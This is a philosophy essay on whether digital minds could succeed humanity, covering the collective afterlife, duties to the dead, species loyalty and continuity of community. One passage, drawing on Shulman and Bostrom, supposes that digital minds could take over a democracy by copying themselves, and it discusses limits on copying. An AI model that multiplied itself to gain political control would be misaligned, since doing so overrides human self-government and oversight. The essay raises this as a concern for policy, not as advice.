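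### Could digital minds be our heirs?

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher accepts Scheffler's claim that a collective afterlife helps to give our lives meaning, and infers that we have reason to pursue projects that make a lasting one more likely. He thinks that artificial offspring would do this better than biological children. His reason for creating them is that our own lives would be more meaningful now, whereas Shiller appeals to how good the offspring's lives would be. Danaher is also happy for people to keep having human children.

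Danaher uses "offspring" to mean beings who resemble us in how they think and what they care about, but are less frail. They need not begin as children or have a special bond with anyone. He argues that genes cannot be what matters, because people in the infertile world despair about the absence of strangers as well as of their own descendants. He thinks what matters is that future beings live roughly as we do, pursue similar projects and are willing to build on our knowledge, art and traditions.

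Danaher gives several reasons why artificial offspring might do this better than humans. They could pursue knowledge more tirelessly and with less weakness of will, and women would not have to bear them. They could also survive the long journeys to other stars that our descendants will have to make before the Sun destroys the Earth. This last reason bears on an objection by the philosopher Mark Johnston, who reviewed Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* in *Boston Review*. Johnston compares Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme, because each generation relies on the next to give its life meaning, and one generation will be the last. Danaher doubts that the last generation's problem would spread back to us, but he thinks a longer chain of generations is better anyway. He does not want the offspring to be much cleverer than humans, in case they stop caring about our projects.

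Danaher argues that we could be as invested in artificial successors as in human ones. He reruns the asteroid case with a next generation made up entirely of beings like Data from *Star Trek*, and he thinks we would feel much the same despair at their destruction. But anyone would be appalled by the violent deaths of billions of people, whoever they were. Scheffler introduced the infertile world to set that reaction aside. A more telling question would be how much better the people in the infertile world would feel if they learned that artificial beings were going to succeed them. A composer might feel much better, but a cancer researcher might not, since her successors would never have cancer.

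In a footnote, Scheffler considers a case in which a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appears as humans die out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. But he doubts it would seem as good to us as the survival of our own species, partly because we might not feel at home in their future.

Danaher defines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of human-like beings after our deaths, on Earth or elsewhere in the universe, in conditions roughly like ours. These beings need no particular connection to us. Suppose astronomers discovered such beings on a planet a thousand light years away, and that they made music and studied physics. By this definition we would have a collective afterlife even if no human child were ever born again. Yet the news would hardly comfort the people in James's novel. The distant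 beings would live on after us, but nobody would have taught them our songs, and they wouldn't know that we had ever lived.

Digital minds would have to inherit something from humanity to count as its heirs. Danaher could add this as a condition, since he already wants our digital offspring to build on our traditions. But it would then be harder for him to treat their relationship with humans as optional. People pass on much of their way of life by living with the next generation, and a mind created as an adult with a library in its memory would get only what people had written down.

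### What we owe the dead

We are also the collective afterlife of people who died before us. Patrick Kaczmarek and S. J. Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that causing human extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it. It would wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. They suggest that someone who makes a sacrifice for another person's good entrusts that person with a duty to get as much value from the sacrifice as possible.

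During the siege of Leningrad, botanists starved to death guarding a seed collection they refused to eat because farmers would need it after the war. If we carelessly threw the collection away, many people would think we had let those botanists down.

In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns argues that it is ambiguous what realising the benefits of a sacrifice involves, and that Kaczmarek and Beard assume without support that people benefit from coming into existence. The ambiguity matters if humanity ends gradually. People have been eating crops bred from the Leningrad seeds for eighty years, so perhaps the botanists have already achieved what they died for. Or perhaps they died for everyone who would ever need the seeds, in which case we would fail them by ending humanity.

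Either answer to the second criticism causes trouble. If coming into existence with a good life does not benefit anyone, then the humans whom extinction prevents from existing miss out on nothing that the dead wanted to give them. If it does, digital minds could benefit too, perhaps more, so a duty to get as much value as possible from a sacrifice could favour replacing humanity.

An opponent of replacement would do better to ask what the dead left behind and for whom. Seeds they saved would be no use to digital minds, which don't eat. But if a librarian died saving manuscripts from a fire, digital minds could read them, and might understand them better than we do. The librarian presumably imagined human readers, but she may also have imagined readers who spoke her language, and we wouldn't think that translating the manuscripts betrayed her.

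Some communities count the dead as members. The Kenyan theologian John Mbiti described an African conception of the "living-dead", who stay in the community as long as someone who knew them remembers them by name. On that conception, a digital grandson might keep his grandmother in the community for centuries after her human grandchildren have died.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

Someone might prefer humanity to continue simply because she is human. Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in the essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He thought humans do not have to prove they matter more than other beings from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. We can only start from human concerns. He imagines wise and benevolent aliens who know our history well and conclude that things will not improve in this part of the universe until we are gone. Some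 humans might be persuaded, but Williams thought the remaining question for us would be whose side we were on.

Siding with humans because we are human sounds uncomfortably like racism, since a white supremacist could also say that he is on his own side. Williams argued that the two are different. When people tried to justify racial discrimination, they usually made up stories about the intelligence or character of the people they mistreated, because "he is black" was not much of a reason even to them. But people offer "she's a human being" as a reason for helping someone and see no need to add anything.

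This is a good description of how people talk, but until now they have rarely had to choose between a human and a nonhuman person. "She's a human being" has mostly served to include people whom others wanted to leave out. A firefighter who refused to rescue a digital woman from a burning building because she was not human would be using the phrase to exclude her.

Shulman and Bostrom, who cite Williams, think anyone tempted by such a view should first consider how people have used similar views to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. They accept that we may owe different things to minds very different from ours. Some digital minds could differ more from one another than a human does from a cat. But they point out that such differences do not justify treating a close copy of a human mind worse than a human, or giving less weight to greater needs.

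Another possible principle, which does not mention species, is that we might owe more to beings who are closely integrated into our communities than to distant strangers. Something like this is needed to defend how most states spend far more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. But the principle would also favour digital minds who worked among us, for example as advisers, administrators or personal assistants. We might have closer ties to them than to humans on the other side of the world.

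Williams's question has no clear answer in such a community. If Ann has a digital daughter, a human brother and a digital colleague of thirty years, there are not two sides for her to choose between. She could also be loyal to the human species, but she would need a reason to put it before her family and colleagues.

Digital minds that joined a human community would also have claims on its resources. Shulman and Bostrom observe that if the state paid everyone a basic income according to how much they would benefit, it might have to choose between a day of life for a human and a year of life for a digital mind. Digital members could take over a democracy by copying themselves. If one digital mind made a copy of itself every day, the copies would outnumber a town of 1,000 humans in less than three years. If every copy also copied itself daily, they would outnumber the town in ten days.

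Shulman and Bostrom think a community could fairly restrict how digital minds copy themselves, because it would place similar limits on humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, the law would probably limit how many they could have, and someone who copied herself before an election might have to share her one vote with her copies. Nicholas Agar thinks we have a reason not to create such beings at all, since they would have strong claims on our resources once they existed. His advice is most useful before anyone has a digital daughter or colleague.

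### Strangers, children and copies

Suppose that the last humans die and that digital minds with no connection to them arrive a century later. They might have wonderful communities of their own, but none of ours would have continued. If they learned Welsh from old recordings, they would be more like archaeologists than like the people who revived Cornish in the twentieth century, more than a hundred years after it had died out as an everyday language. Those people lived in the places that the old words named, and many were descended from Cornish speakers. On every view in this section except Danaher's definition of an afterlife, humans have much less reason to be glad of such successors than of ones they had known.

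Suppose instead that human families bring up digital children over many generations, while fewer and fewer human children are born. The digital children learn Welsh at home, join the choir and hear the same stories about their great-grandparents. They can teach all of this to digital children of their own. If Taylor is right about what a language is, Welsh would continue among them, as a language does when the children of immigrants grow up speaking it.

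Some practices would not survive so easily, and communities would disagree about which ones mattered. A mind that never eats cannot fast on Yom Kippur. In about 1700 the rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi decided that a golem, an artificial man, could not count towards the ten people needed for public prayer. But the golem in the Talmudic story he relied on could not speak, and he might have found it harder to exclude one that could argue for its inclusion. A community that excluded digital minds would end with its last human member, so it would have a strong reason to want humans to continue.

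A third possibility is that the last humans copy their minds into computers before they die. Whether the copies would be the same people matters less for communities than for friendship, because communities have always survived the deaths of their members. If everyone in a choir had a copy, the copies would know all the songs and remember who had quarrelled with whom, so they would continue the choir better than any newcomers could. But if only rich people could afford copies, a language spoken in a few poor villages might disappear. Making many copies of one person would not help, since a thousand copies of the same alto could not form a choir. Copies who never died might also have little reason to bring up anyone new, although teaching newcomers is a large part of what a choir does.

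The value of community is therefore a reason to prefer successors who have lived with us, or who remember doing so, to strangers with better lives. It is also a reason to care how digital minds are created and who raises them, but it does not rule out a digital future.

There is still a case for humans continuing, even if digital minds could sustain communities without them. A village that welcomes newcomers still cares whether the old families have a future there. If the newcomers could run the choir, speak the language and look after the graves without help, the old families could be glad of it and still hope to have grandchildren in the village. They would have no right to send the newcomers away, but the newcomers' success would not give them a reason to leave.
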